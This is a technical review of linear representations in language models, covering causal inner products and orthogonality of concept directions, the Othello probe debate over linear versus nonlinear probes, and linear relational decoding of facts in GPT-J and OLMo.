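These are the two conditions a steering direction has to meet, and with a full basis only one direction meets them.

The definition alone is almost impossible to refute with a short list of concepts, because any linearly independent directions are orthogonal under some inner product matrix M. For example, 27 linearly independent concept directions in 4,096 dimensions always have a causal inner product. A test therefore needs an M chosen without using the concepts under test.

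### Estimating it from the vocabulary

Park and colleagues derive M from a statistical assumption about words drawn uniformly from the vocabulary, rather than from running text. They assume that such a word's dot products with the steering directions of two separable concepts are uncorrelated. For example, learning that a random word is French reveals little about whether it is female.

Let the columns of G be the directions of d mutually separable concepts, each scaled to length 1 under M. Orthogonality means

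GᵀMG = I, so M⁻¹ = GGᵀ

The steering directions are the columns of MG, which equals G⁻ᵀ. If they give uncorrelated readings, then for some diagonal matrix D with positive entries

G⁻¹ Cov(γ) G⁻ᵀ = D⁻¹, so Gᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ G = D

The argument does not determine D, whose d entries depend on how widely the vocabulary spreads along each concept. Park and colleagues say they have no principle for choosing it and set D = I, which gives M = Cov(γ)⁻¹. Because D is diagonal, the inverse covariance makes these d concepts orthogonal whatever D's entries are, and it maps each one to the right steering direction. But a wrong D distorts their relative lengths, and therefore the angles involving any concept outside the basis.

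For the four words, the covariance matrix and its inverse are

Cov = [[0.5, 0.5], [0.5, 1]]

Cov⁻¹ = [[4, −2], [−2, 2]]

The inverse maps the gender direction (1, 0) to (4, −2), the steering direction found earlier. Since (4, −2) · (1, 2) = 0, gender and language are orthogonal under this inner product. The inner product also doesn't depend on the arbitrary choice of coordinates. If A transforms the word vectors, the covariance becomes A Cov Aᵀ, and A cancels out of γ_Wᵀ Cov⁻¹ γ_Z. All three versions of the four-word model therefore give the same angle, 90 degrees.

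However, the result now depends on the word list. The assumption holds in the example because each combination of gender and language occurs once. Without "reine", every remaining female word is English, and the angle between gender and language falls to 60 degrees, although no word vector has moved. Real vocabularies have gaps like this. For example, LLaMA-2 has no single token for "princess".

### Comparing 27 concepts in pairs

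Park and colleagues computed this inner product for all 351 pairs of their 27 concepts and plotted the absolute values as a heatmap. Most were close to zero. The larger values formed blocks. One block was among the ten concepts about verb forms and derivations, and another was among the four translations. This fits the theory, because many concepts within a block are not separable. For example, a verb cannot change from "add" to "adds" and to "adding" at once.

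Shared words would produce such blocks anyway. The directions from "add" to "adds" and from "add" to "adding" both come from subtracting the vector for "add". Even if every word had a random vector, two directions averaged over the same base verbs would have a cosine of about 0.5.

An overlap between capitalisation and language is harder to explain this way. The capitalisation direction, estimated from pairs such as (always, Always), overlapped with three of the four translation directions but not with French-to-Spanish. Park and colleagues suggest that French and Spanish share capitalisation rules, whereas German capitalises all its nouns. Their word lists include pairs such as (ami, Freund) and (Arbeit, trabajo) that change case along with language, which supports this explanation. Random vectors would overlap this way only if the lists shared words. These overlaps are therefore the most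 persuasive entries in the heatmap, because the reason orthogonality fails there can be checked.

### Joy, sadness and nonsense

The zeros are much weaker evidence. The main dispute about them began with a follow-up paper. Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, extended the theory from contrasts such as male and female to categories such as "animal", which have no natural opposite. Each category gets a vector ℓ with a definite length. Ideally, every animal word has the same dot product with ℓ(animal), and every other word has a dot product of zero. Steering towards "animal" should not change the odds of "mammal" against "bird", and from this requirement they prove that

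ℓ(animal) ⊥ ℓ(mammal) − ℓ(animal)

The test used Gemma-2B, a Google model with 2,048 dimensions, and 593 noun categories from WordNet, a database that sorts English words into a hierarchy. The angles were close to 90 degrees.

In *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*, Golechha and Schoots (2024) ran the same code on words for emotions and on five nonsense categories of about a hundred unrelated objects each. The plots looked much the same. Joy appeared orthogonal to sadness, though the researchers expected opposites to point in opposite directions. The nonsense categories appeared orthogonal too.

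*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* (Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2024) gives two reasons for the near-orthogonality. First, random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly orthogonal. Their cosines average zero with a standard deviation of 1/√d, where d is the dimension, which is 0.022 in Gemma-2B. Second, whitening, the change of coordinates that turns the inverse-covariance inner product into the ordinary one, equalises the spread of the vocabulary in every direction. This removes components that many words share and leaves the words closer to orthogonal. When there are few words, whitening erases the original geometry completely. Three words in two dimensions always form an equilateral triangle after whitening, unless they started on one line, which is why dropping "reine" gave exactly 60 degrees.

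They also made up a hierarchy. Suppose six tokens, a to f, have orthogonal vectors of length 1. Call a, b and c "bleggs", and call a on its own a "lant". If a category's vector is the average of its words, then

ℓ(blegg) · (ℓ(lant) − ℓ(blegg)) = 1/3 − 1/3 = 0

The theorem's conclusion holds even for meaningless categories. (Golechha and colleagues write ℓ(blegg) as a sum, which would give −2, but the average has the length that the 2024 definition requires.) A real model has more words than dimensions, so the result would be only approximate.

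Park, the first author of both papers being criticized, replied that the plot of joy and sadness never used an estimated vector for joy. With both vectors estimated, their cosine was 0.22, about ten times the standard deviation for random directions. Joy and sadness are therefore not orthogonal in Gemma-2B, which is what we should expect of two kinds of emotion if each contains the vector for "emotion". The two sides also disagreed about what to expect. In an email exchange that Golechha and Schoots describe, the other side argued that joy and sadness are separable, since some contexts make both words more likely. Whether a cosine of 0.22 is a success or a failure therefore depends on whether the two concepts count as separable, which someone has to decide before measuring.

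### Results that beat a random baseline

Park conceded that the first experiments lacked baselines, and a revised version of the 2024 paper added several. One replaces each category's parent with a random category, which moves the cosine between ℓ(child) − ℓ(parent) and ℓ(parent) far from zero. Lee and colleagues point out that this shift follows mostly from arithmetic. If the child and a random "parent" are nearly orthogonal, the dot product in that cosine is close to −‖ℓ(parent)‖², which cannot be zero. If the two category vectors have equal length, the cosine would be about −0.71.

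The arithmetic also counts against part of the objection, because random category vectors would *fail* the hierarchical test. High dimension alone therefore cannot explain why real categories pass. The made-up hierarchy passes because the lants are a subset of the bleggs. Similarly, the right angles remained when Park and colleagues shuffled the word vectors, which destroys the meaning of the categories but keeps the subsets.

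They then broke the subset relation between child and parent categories by estimating each category's vector from its own random 70 per cent of words. The real vectors stayed orthogonal, but the cosines of the shuffled ones fell to around −0.2. A simple calculation gives nearly the same number. If all words were orthogonal and each category's vector were an average of its words, the expected cosine would be about −0.24 for a child half the size of its parent and −0.16 for one a quarter of the size. Real word vectors avoid this drop because animal words, for example, have something in common, so different samples of them give nearly the same animal vector.

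When Park and colleagues estimated a category's vector from 70 per cent of its words, the remaining 30 per cent had close to the expected projection on it, while random words had projections near zero. After shuffling, the projections of the left-out words also fell to near zero. This result clearly beats the baseline, but it is evidence for a shared direction, not for orthogonality. The same is true of the positive cosines between siblings such as "bird" and "mammal", which disappeared after shuffling.

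The steering results need the same comparison. Adding a vector of length 1 from "plant" towards "animal" raised the log-odds of animal words over plant words by 5.13 on average. The definition requires that this leave the log-odds of reptiles over mammals unchanged for every word pair. The average change was only −0.06, but the standard deviation across pairs was 1.22, enough to multiply or divide the odds of a typical pair by more than three. After whitening, pairs of words drawn at random from the vocabulary would have an average change of zero and a standard deviation of √2, or 1.41, so the side effects on reptiles and mammals were hardly smaller than those on arbitrary words.

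A pattern that passes these controls may still have a different cause from the one proposed. Words close together in WordNet tend to appear near each other in text. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, fitted an exponential curve to the decline of co-occurrence with WordNet distance and built word vectors from the curve alone. These vectors reproduced the near-orthogonality of parent and child seen in Gemma-2B, which did not appear when parents were randomly reassigned. The right angles were approximate even in this noise-free model. The geometry therefore reflects real structure in language, but it does not show that the model represents "animal" separately from "mammal or bird" so that each can be controlled independently.

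### More concepts than dimensions

Exact orthogonality also runs into a limit that no experiment can remove. Suppose v₁, …, v_m are nonzero, mutually orthogonal vectors, and some combination of them is zero:

c₁v₁ + … + c_m v_m = 0

Suppose the nonzero vectors v_i are orthogonal to one another and Σ c_i v_i = 0. Taking the inner product of both sides with v_j leaves c_j⟨v_j, v_j⟩ = 0, so every c_j is zero. The vectors are therefore linearly independent, and a d-dimensional space holds at most d of them. This limit is the same for every inner product, so changing M cannot raise it. LLaMA-2 7B's representation space has 4,096 dimensions, so if the model represents 4,097 concepts that are all separable from one another, it has no causal inner product.

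The same limit applies to steering each concept without changing the others. Suppose each concept i has a steering direction λ_i with λ_i · γ_i > 0 and λ_i · γ_j = 0 for every other concept j. If a linear combination of the γs is zero, taking its dot product with each λ_i shows that every coefficient is zero. The γs are therefore linearly independent, so there are at most d of them. With more than d concepts, some steering vector must have side effects.

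These violations can be very small, however. Put the cosines between m directions in a table. It has rank at most d and ones along its diagonal, which forces its squared entries to add up to at least m²/d. The average squared cosine between different concepts is therefore at least

(m − d) / (d(m − 1))

For 8,192 concepts in 4,096 dimensions, the root-mean-square cosine must be at least 0.011. As the number of concepts grows, this minimum rises towards 1/√d, or 0.016, the value for random directions. So with many more concepts than dimensions, no arrangement can be much more orthogonal than a random one.

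The orthogonality test can confirm little. Golechha and colleagues say that cosines would have to be clearly smaller than 1/√d to beat the baseline. Cosines that small are geometrically possible for 27 concepts, but directions estimated from a few dozen word pairs contain random errors, which themselves produce cosines of about 1/√d.

The test can still fail, provided the researcher states a tolerance. Without one, a defender can call any cosine "approximately" zero. Suppose a researcher lists the separable pairs in advance and predicts that 95 per cent of them will have absolute cosines below 0.05. Random directions would also pass, so passing proves little. But a separable pair with a cosine of 0.3 would be 19 standard deviations from the random average, and many such pairs would refute the prediction. Even then, the covariance estimate may be wrong, as it was when "reine" was missing.

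### Which cosines count as evidence

Yao and colleagues (September 2026) generalise the problem of arbitrary coordinates. Steering vectors and probes belong to different spaces, so they transform differently. If A changes the coordinates, a steering vector v becomes Av and a probe w becomes A⁻ᵀw. The dot product w · v, which is the amount by which steering moves the probe's reading, stays the same, but the cosine between w and v generally changes.

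They therefore ask that every claim name the transformations that count as mere changes of description. A larger set makes for a stronger claim, because fewer quantities survive it:

| Changes that count as redescription | Quantities that survive |
|---|---|
| Any invertible linear map, plus a shift | Rank, span, whether one subspace contains another |
| Rotations, reflections, shifts and uniform rescaling | The above, plus cosines, leading principal components and nearest neighbours |
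| Rotations, reflections and shifts only | All of the above, plus lengths, distances and steering strength |

Researchers cannot just pick the last row, because the architecture sets a minimum. In an attention block, each head takes dot products between a query vector from the current position and key vectors from earlier ones. Multiplying all queries in a standard head by an invertible matrix and all keys by its inverse transpose leaves these dot products, and so the head's output, unchanged. But it can change the cosines between keys to almost any values, so those cosines are not evidence about what the head computes. Yao and colleagues apply this argument to KeyDiff, a method that saves memory by discarding keys according to their cosines. They accept that the method works but reject key geometry as the explanation. The transformation does not affect the residual stream, so the argument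 does not rule out claims about angles there.

Yao and colleagues' argument implies that other common observations are inadequate as they stand. A high cosine between a probe and a steering vector does not show that the two found the same thing unless the researcher names and defends an inner product. Directions from two layers are not comparable just because both are lists of 4,096 numbers. Two successful interventions also may not support the same claim. In a study of how models refuse requests, Arditi and colleagues added a vector to the activations, which depends on the vector's length, and separately removed the component along it, which depends only on its direction. Both interventions worked, but Yao and colleagues regard them as evidence about two different mathematical objects.

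For unembedding vectors, the argument rules out ordinary cosines but not those that Park and colleagues computed with the inverse covariance, which stay the same under any invertible change of coordinates. The argument doesn't settle whether the inverse covariance is the right inner product. Yao and colleagues see this question as the exact point of dispute with Golechha and colleagues. One could test it independently by estimating steering directions from pairs of contexts and comparing them with Cov⁻¹γ_W. Park and colleagues did not run this comparison in their LLaMA-2 experiments, where they computed the steering directions from the word vectors.

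Yao and colleagues accept the objection that the angles in a trained model are facts about its particular weights, even if other weights would compute the same function. But they hold that such facts concern only those weights and the training run that produced them. A broader claim requires finding the same angles in models retrained from different random starting points.

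## Othello boards: when a nonlinear probe beats a linear one

Angles between directions depend on the choice of coordinates, but the accuracy of the best linear probe does not, because its weights can absorb any invertible linear change. Comparisons between linear and nonlinear probes therefore don't depend on that choice either. When a nonlinear probe reads a concept well and a linear one fails, the result suggests that the concept is not represented linearly. That inference proved premature in the best-known case, a network trained on the board game Othello.

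### A board inside the network

Othello players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each move traps the opponent's discs in a line between two of the mover's own and flips them to the mover's colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer with 512-dimensional activations to predict legal next moves from the moves so far. Each token named a square, such as A4, so the training data included no boards, disc colours or rules. After training on 20 million randomly generated games, the model's top prediction was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent for an untrained copy.

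Li and colleagues then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes misclassified between 20.4 and 23.1 per cent of squares, depending on the layer. Nonlinear probes, each a small neural network with one hidden layer, misclassified between 1.7 and 11.3 per cent. On an untrained network the nonlinear probes misclassified more than 25 per cent, so their low error on the trained network did not come from the probes alone.

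The network also used this information. Li and colleagues picked a square, adjusted the activations by gradient descent until the nonlinear probe's output for that square changed, and resumed the computation. They then compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting missing and spurious moves as errors. The network averaged 0.12 errors over 1,000 positions, compared with 2.68 without the adjustment. On another 1,000 boards that no legal game could produce, it averaged 0.06, compared with 2.59. Li and colleagues concluded that the representation appeared to be "nonlinear in an essential way".

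### The same network with new labels

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, probed the same network with different labels. Instead of asking whether a disc was black or white, they asked whether it belonged to the player whose turn it was ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). The accuracies below give the lowest and highest of eight layers:

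| Probe | Labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | black, white, empty | 62.2–75.0% |
| Nonlinear | black, white, empty | 63.4–98.7% |
| Linear | mine, yours, empty | 90.9–99.6% |

With the new labels, a linear probe did slightly better than the nonlinear probe had done with the old ones.

Nanda and colleagues also repeated the intervention using addition instead of gradient descent. To flip a disc, they added the probe's "mine" or "yours" vector to the activation at each layer. This left an average of 0.10 errors, compared with 0.12 for the nonlinear method and 2.72 for no intervention. Adding the "empty" vector to erase a disc left an average of 0.02 errors, compared with 0.11 and 2.73 respectively. The earlier interventions had therefore shown that the network uses its representation of the board, but not that this representation is nonlinear, since gradient descent through a nonlinear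 probe can also push an activation along a straight line.

Other evidence suggests that the network uses the categories "mine" and "yours". Some attention heads attend only to the current player's moves and others only to the opponent's, switching between odd and even positions at every turn. Linear probes also identified the discs that the latest move had flipped. When Nanda and colleagues subtracted the "flipped" direction for one such disc, errors relative to the altered board fell from 1.69 to 0.49.

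These results do not cover everything the network uses. From about the middle of the game, it often works out the legal moves before the layer where the probes first read the whole board correctly. Nanda and colleagues suggest that it may have simpler methods for finding legal moves late in the game, when few squares are empty. For the strong version of the hypothesis to hold, the features those methods use would have to be linear too.

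### Why a linear probe cannot read a product

Let m be +1 for a disc that is mine and −1 for one that is yours. Let t be +1 on black's turn and −1 on white's, and let c be +1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one. Then

c = m × t

For example, a disc that is "yours" on white's turn is black, because (−1) × (−1) = 1.

Suppose the network stores m and t along two directions, and that they are independent and equally likely to be +1 or −1. A linear probe can use only a weighted sum of m and t plus a constant. Colour is the product c = mt, so the average of c × m is the average of m²t. Since m² is always 1, this equals the average of t, which is zero, so m is uncorrelated with colour. By the same argument, so is t. The least-squares linear estimate of c is therefore zero for every disc.

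The four combinations of m and t are the corners of a square, with black at two opposite corners and white at the other two, so no straight line separates black from white. A line can get three of the four right by cutting off one corner, but ordinary logistic training doesn't find such a line, because its loss is lowest when both weights are zero. Lee and Kondor (2026) tested this case in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*. They embedded two such variables in a 64-dimensional space and trained probes to tell whether the two were equal. Linear probes scored 50.1 per cent, which is chance, and quadratic probes scored 100 per cent.

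A nonlinear probe needs only two hidden units to compute the product:

m × t = max(0, m + t) + max(0, −m − t) − 1

The nonlinear probe for colour could therefore succeed by reading two linearly stored features and multiplying them.

This account also predicts how badly the linear probe should do. The board starts with four discs and fills over about 60 moves, so on average about half the squares are empty. A probe that identified every empty square and guessed the colour of every disc would score about 75 per cent. Nanda and colleagues' linear probes for black and white scored between 74.4 and 75.0 per cent in every layer but the first.

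The arithmetic alone does not favour either set of labels, because "mine" is also the product of colour and turn (m = c × t). If the network had stored colour and turn, a linear probe could have read colour easily but could not have read "mine". Whether the network appears to represent colour linearly also depends on the test data. A linear probe fails to read colour over all positions, but it succeeds almost perfectly on the half where it is black's turn, because "black" and "mine" are the same label there.

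### When relabelling is fair

The network and the type of probe stayed the same, so the entire gain came from the experimenters' choice of concept. Nanda and colleagues take this as a warning against "projecting our preconceptions" onto a model. But it also makes it easy for a defender of the hypothesis to dismiss any failed linear probe, since the probe might succeed with other labels.

If defenders of the linear claim can relabel concepts without limit, no probe result can falsify it. They can pick a direction at random and define a new concept as "any position whose activation has a positive dot product with this direction", which a linear probe can identify perfectly. Requiring the label to depend only on the input doesn't rule this out, because the network computes its activations from the input.

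A fair limit would therefore require a short rule that someone can state and apply without running the network. "Mine" meets this requirement because anyone can work it out from the list of moves, and a single rule covers all 64 squares.

The new labels should also preserve the information in the old ones. "Mine" and "yours" do, because you can recover the exact colours from them if you know whose turn it is. Merging black and white into "occupied" would also have let a linear probe succeed, since Nanda and colleagues could tell empty squares from occupied ones with 98.9 per cent accuracy right after the first attention block, but it would have left open how the network stores colour.

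Researchers should test new labels in ways that could show the labels are wrong. Nanda and colleagues checked theirs on 1,000 games the probes had not seen, and then by intervening on the model. A researcher who tries many relabellings should also report how many failed.

In the scheme of Lee and colleagues, the feature is part of the claim, so even a fair relabelling makes a new claim. The original claim, that a linear probe can read black and white from this network with 95 per cent accuracy, is still false. But the relabelling can change whether that failure counts against the strong version, which covers only features the network uses. If the network uses mine and yours instead of black and white, its failure to store colour along a direction isn't a counterexample to the strong version.

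Relabelling a feature sometimes makes no difference to any experiment. Nanda and colleagues imagine a network that computes gravity and has a neuron whose activation equals the squared distance between two objects. The neuron represents distance nonlinearly but squared distance linearly, and they suggest that the natural choice may be "in the eye of the beholder". The two descriptions differ only in which quantity is called the feature, so they predict the same activations and the same effect of changing the neuron's activation from 4 to 9.

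### Features too crowded for a linear reader

A nonlinear probe can also win when the labels are right and the network does add up its features linearly. The smallest example has three features in two dimensions, with their vectors 120 degrees apart:

v₁ = (1, 0), v₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), v₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

Suppose at most one feature is active at a time, with strength 1. A probe for the first feature's strength should then give 1 for v₁ and 0 for v₂, v₃ and the zero vector. No linear probe can do this. Its constant term would have to be zero to give 0 for the zero vector, and because the three vectors add up to zero, its readings for them would also add up to zero, not 1. A nonlinear probe can give the right values by taking the first coordinate and replacing negative values with zero. A linear probe with a threshold of 0.5 could still tell whether the first feature is present, so in this example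 the nonlinear probe does better only when we need exact strengths.

The gap widens as more features become active at once. In the bounds of Garg and colleagues, the number of dimensions sufficient to read m features, with up to k active, grows with k² for linear probes but only roughly with k for nonlinear ones. The k² comes from interference between features. If each active feature can disturb a reading by up to μ, the total disturbance can reach kμ, so a tolerance of ε requires μ to be below about ε/k. Fitting m directions with overlaps this small takes on the order of (log m)/μ² dimensions, or (k² log m)/ε². Their lower bound shows that no other arrangement of vectors can reduce this by much more than a factor of log k.

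The nonlinear method comes from compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse signals from few measurements. It requires every feature's vector, and it finds the combination of features that produces the observed activation with the smallest total strength.

For 100 million possible features, with natural logarithms and all constants ignored, the formulas give:

| Active features (k) | Enough for nonlinear reading: k log(m/k) | Required for linear reading: (k²/log k) log(m/k) | Enough for linear reading: k² log m |
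|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 161 | 700 | 1,842 |
| 100 | 1,382 | 30,000 | 184,207 |

In a space of 4,096 dimensions, both methods would work with 10 active features, but only the nonlinear one would work with 100. The table illustrates how the requirements grow and is not an estimate for any real model. A tolerance of 0.1, for instance, would multiply the last column by 100. Adding a constant and a nonlinear activation function to a linear probe worked for three features, but Garg and colleagues report that it does not greatly increase the number of features the probe can handle.

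However, these bounds require accurate readings on every possible input, including those where all the interference pushes a reading the same way. On typical inputs, much of the interference cancels. With random directions in 4,096 dimensions, each active feature disturbs a reading by about 0.016, and a hundred active features disturb it by about √100 times as much, or 0.16. A probe that only has to tell 0 from 1 would rarely be wrong. Crowding can easily explain a small gap between linear and nonlinear probes, or a large gap in their estimates of feature strength. It is less likely to explain why a linear probe does no better than chance at a yes-or-no question.

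Crowding is also a poor explanation for the Othello gap. The board needs at most 192 features (three states for each of 64 squares), and the network has 512 dimensions. If crowding had been the problem, changing the labels would not have closed the gap.

### What the probe computes for itself

A third possibility is that the probe computes the answer itself. Li and colleagues guarded against this by testing their nonlinear probes on an untrained network. That control rules out a probe that can compute the board from whatever information random weights preserve, but not one that combines features only the trained network has computed, as the Othello probe probably did with "mine" and "turn".

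Lee and Kondor propose limiting what a nonlinear probe can do. They prove that, under mild conditions, the final-layer activations of two models with identical outputs can differ only by an affine map (an invertible linear map plus a shift). A fair family of probes should therefore stay the same under affine maps, so that what it can read doesn't depend on the arbitrary choice of coordinates. They also require the family to be a finite-dimensional vector space, which limits its flexibility. The only families that meet both requirements are polynomials up to a fixed degree, starting with linear probes at degree one and quadratic probes at degree two.

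The proposal replaces the vague question of whether some neural network can read the concept with a more precise one about the lowest degree that works. But the symmetry argument covers only the final layer, and Lee and Kondor note that middle layers may have other symmetries. The second requirement, not the symmetry, excludes small neural networks. A network with a fixed number of hidden units can absorb an affine map into its first layer, just as a linear probe can, but the sum of two such networks may need twice as many units.

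A low degree doesn't guarantee a simple probe, either. A full quadratic probe on 4,096 dimensions has about 8.4 million coefficients, enough to memorise a large training set. Lee and Kondor therefore prefer a restricted form with a single product:

f(h) = (u · h + a)(v · h + b) + w · h + e

This has only about 12,000 coefficients and is exactly the form needed to represent colour in Othello, with u reading "mine" and v reading "turn". If the product account is right, such a probe should read black and white from Li and colleagues' network almost perfectly.

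### Gains and null results in recent models

Lee and Kondor's main test on language models concerns subject–verb agreement. They took three Pythia models, with 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, and trained 30 linear probes for properties of single words. They then gave the probes' scores for a subject and a verb to a second probe, which predicted whether the two agreed in number. They measured success by AUROC, the chance that a random agreeing pair scores higher than a random disagreeing one, so guessing would score 0.5. A linear second probe scored between 0.733 and 0.755, and one with a single product scored between 0.901 and 0.955. A full quadratic probe scored between 0.819 and 0.872, worse than the single-product probe, although it was nearly perfect on its training data.

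The gain of 17 to 20 points in this experiment cannot be evidence of a nonlinear code. Lee and Kondor paired each subject with a verb from a different sentence, so the model never processed the two together and had no agreement to represent. The second probe computed agreement itself from scores that linear probes had already extracted. If anything, the result supports the claim that the model represents number linearly at each word.

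Tehenan, Bolivar Moya and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, found no gain from nonlinear probes. They gave Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct sentences such as "The cup is above the table" and trained probes to identify which of six spatial relations each sentence stated. Linear probes scored 1.00 at layers 8, 16 and 24, and nonlinear probes scored 1.00, 1.00 and 0.97. The label is therefore linearly readable, but the test was easy because every sentence followed one template and named its relation. A probe only had to recover which of six phrases had just appeared.

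A null result can also mean that both probes failed. Garg and Shani (2026), in *When VLMs Destroy What They Know*, studied the text encoder of CLIP, a model that matches captions to images. They trained probes to identify a relation or colour in a caption, then changed that one word and checked whether the probes reported the new one. The table gives accuracy minus chance for activations at the end-of-text token, and for plain word counts:

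| Input to the probe | Relation, linear | Relation, nonlinear | Colour, linear | Colour, nonlinear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 2 | 0.045 | 0.214 | 0.039 | 0.099 |
| Last layer | 0.066 | 0.086 | 0.292 | 0.319 |
| Word counts | 0.359 | 0.218 | 0.359 | 0.259 |

At the last layer, the nonlinear probe barely improved on the linear one for relations, and both were close to chance. A linear probe on the relation word's own tokens scored 0.933 out of a possible 0.938, so the relation was still present elsewhere in the network. Garg and Shani conclude that the model loses the relation when it condenses the caption into one vector, rather than storing it there in a nonlinear form. This conclusion calls for some caution, because the nonlinear probe did worse than the linear one on word counts, even though they contain the changed word explicitly. A more flexible probe is harder to train, so its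 failure is weaker evidence that the information is missing.

Of the gains in these comparisons, only the relation result at layer 2 counts against linear decoding of something the model had processed. It comes from one data split with 242 test captions. Crowding is a plausible cause, because the captions average 37 words and a single vector must hold traces of all of them.

### What a nonlinear gain would have to show

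Refuting a claim of linear *decoding* takes relatively little evidence. The claim must be fixed in advance, and the linear probe must fail on new inputs even with ample training data and careful tuning. A nonlinear probe must also succeed on the same inputs but fail on an untrained network, to show that the trained network contains the information. The probe results for black and white in Othello met this standard, so the network does not make colour linearly decodable across both players' turns.

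Refuting linear *representation* takes more than a nonlinear probe beating a linear one, because the activation could still be a sum of feature vectors. The researcher first has to check whether the nonlinear probe is just combining features that the network stores linearly. A probe that multiplies two linear readouts of the activation can test this without anyone guessing the right labels. If it matches the nonlinear probe's accuracy, the two readouts are candidate features, which the researcher can test separately. In Othello, they should be "mine" and "turn".

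If the gap comes from crowding, where active features interfere with each other, it should shrink on simpler inputs with fewer active features, such as captions of five words instead of 37. A gap that stays the same size suggests that the encoding itself is the cause.

The network must also use the concept in its nonlinear form. Editing the activation through the nonlinear probe should change the output as predicted, and adding a fixed vector should work less well. The Othello network failed this last test. Adding a vector left 0.10 errors, while the nonlinear edit left 0.12. A concept that passed all these tests would be a counterexample to the strong version.

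## Facts a model knows but no linear map recovers

A fact links two things, such as a country and its capital, so the claim that models represent facts linearly is about how a model gets from one activation to another. To complete "The capital of France is", a model has to get from an activation for "France" to one that produces "Paris". *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models* (Hernandez et al., 2023) tests whether one affine map per relation, object = W × subject + b, can replace that step for every subject.

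### Replacing many layers with one map

Let s be the activation at the subject's last token, taken from an early or middle layer. Let o be the final activation, from which the model predicts the first token of the answer. For a fixed relation, the layers in between compute some function o = F(s). Close to any one subject s₀, a smooth function is approximately affine:

F(s) ≈ F(s₀) + J(s − s₀) = Js + [F(s₀) − Js₀]

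J is the Jacobian, the matrix of slopes that Wang and colleagues used to map small changes at a middle layer to changes at the last. Hernandez and colleagues computed J and the bracketed constant at eight example subjects and averaged them to get W and b. J is the same at every subject if F is affine, but if J varies widely, the average may not work for new subjects.

Even for relations that pass, F is not exactly affine. In four relations, moving from one subject to another changed the output 2.5 to 4.3 times as much as the average slope, W, predicted. Hernandez and colleagues therefore multiplied W by a constant β, set to 2.25 for all relations in GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model. This raised the average match with the model from 43 to 59 per cent. They link the shortfall to layer normalisation, which rescales activations and so discards their original length.

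They scored each map in two ways. Faithfulness is the share of new subjects for which the map and the full model give the same first token. Causality tests the map in reverse. To make the model say that Miles Davis plays the guitar, they take o′ from a guitarist, compute

Δs = W†(o′ − o)

and add Δs to the activation for "Miles Davis". W† is an approximate inverse that keeps only the largest components of W, because noise in the small ones would otherwise swamp the result. The edit succeeds if "guitar" becomes the model's top prediction.

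### What passes and what fails

The dataset has 47 relations and more than 10,000 facts. Of the 46 relations with results for GPT-J, 22 (48 per cent) had faithfulness above 60 per cent. The table shows some of the best and worst:

| Relation | Distinct answers in the dataset | Facts GPT-J got right, on average | Faithfulness | Causality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| adjective to comparative | 57 | 60 | 98% | 94% |
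| verb to past tense | 76 | 61 | 95% | 97% |
| country to capital | 24 | 16 | 88% | 99% |
| star to constellation | 31 | 276 | 41% | 27% |
| company to headquarters | 163 | 316 | 21% | 49% |
| Pokémon to its evolution | 44 | 29 | 15% | 25% |
| person to mother | 962 | 183 | 14% | 39% |
| person to father | 968 | 206 | 7% | 28% |
| company to chief executive | 287 | 90 | 6% | 31% |

A constant offset, the form tested with word pairs in LLaMA-2, matched the model less often than the full affine map.

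The successful maps can recover knowledge that doesn't appear in the model's output. Hernandez and colleagues gave GPT-J 11,891 prompts that repeated a falsehood, such as that England's capital is Oslo, and then asked for the fact. The model ranked the true answer first 2 per cent of the time. The maps ranked it first 54 per cent of the time when applied to the activation for the subject.

Some passes are weaker evidence than they look because the test scores only the first token. In *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026) repeated the test on a newer model, OLMo-3-7B, and found a similar spread, from 88 per cent for capitals to 5 per cent for chief executives. Their map for universities scored 59 per cent, but a map that always produced "University" would have scored the same, because that was the model's own first token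 for 54 of the 91 people. Two relations about presidents' years at first scored 100 per cent because the tokenizer put a space before each year, and both the map and the model predicted the space. After a correction, they scored 74 and 79 per cent.

### Why the model has to know the answer

If a linear map fails to produce a company's chief executive, the model may never have learned who it is, and the failure would then not be evidence about how the model stores facts. Hernandez and colleagues ruled this out by testing only facts that GPT-J answered correctly. It correctly named the chief executives of about 90 companies, averaged over trials with different example prompts (their main text gives 69). Yet "no method reaches over 6% faithfulness" on this relation, at any layer they tried.

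Rohweder and colleagues did not apply this filter to their main results, so they compared each map with OLMo-3's wrong answers as well as its right ones. A guess about an obscure person's father may depend on incidental features of the name, so their score of 7 per cent for fathers is weaker evidence than the same score in GPT-J.

They did apply the control in a smaller experiment on capitals, using 22 countries whose capital is not their largest city. OLMo-3 got all 22 capitals right, but the map got only 12. It gave Paris for Morocco and Ivory Coast, and Geneva for Switzerland. So a relation can pass on average and still include facts that the model gets right and the map misses.

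A correct answer shows only that the model can produce the fact from the whole prompt. The fact may not be present in s, the one activation that the map receives. The model might look it up in a later layer, or combine information from several tokens of the company's name. An interchange intervention can test this by replacing s with the activation from another company's name. If the model then names the other company's chief executive, s carries enough information to determine the answer. A failed map is most informative when this swap works. Hernandez and colleagues used the swap as an upper bound for their edits.

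### Frequency as a prediction of where maps fail

Merullo and colleagues proposed in 2025 that training data explain why linear maps recover some relations and not others. As Rohweder and colleagues summarise the finding, maps are more faithful when subjects and objects often appear together in the training text. In GPT-J and OLMo-7B, whose training data are public, Merullo and colleagues found that linear maps formed consistently once a relation's subjects and objects had appeared together roughly one to two thousand times, and sometimes formed below that. Lee and colleagues' survey lists country–capital as a typical frequent relation and company–chief executive as a typical rare one, for which no linear representation was found.

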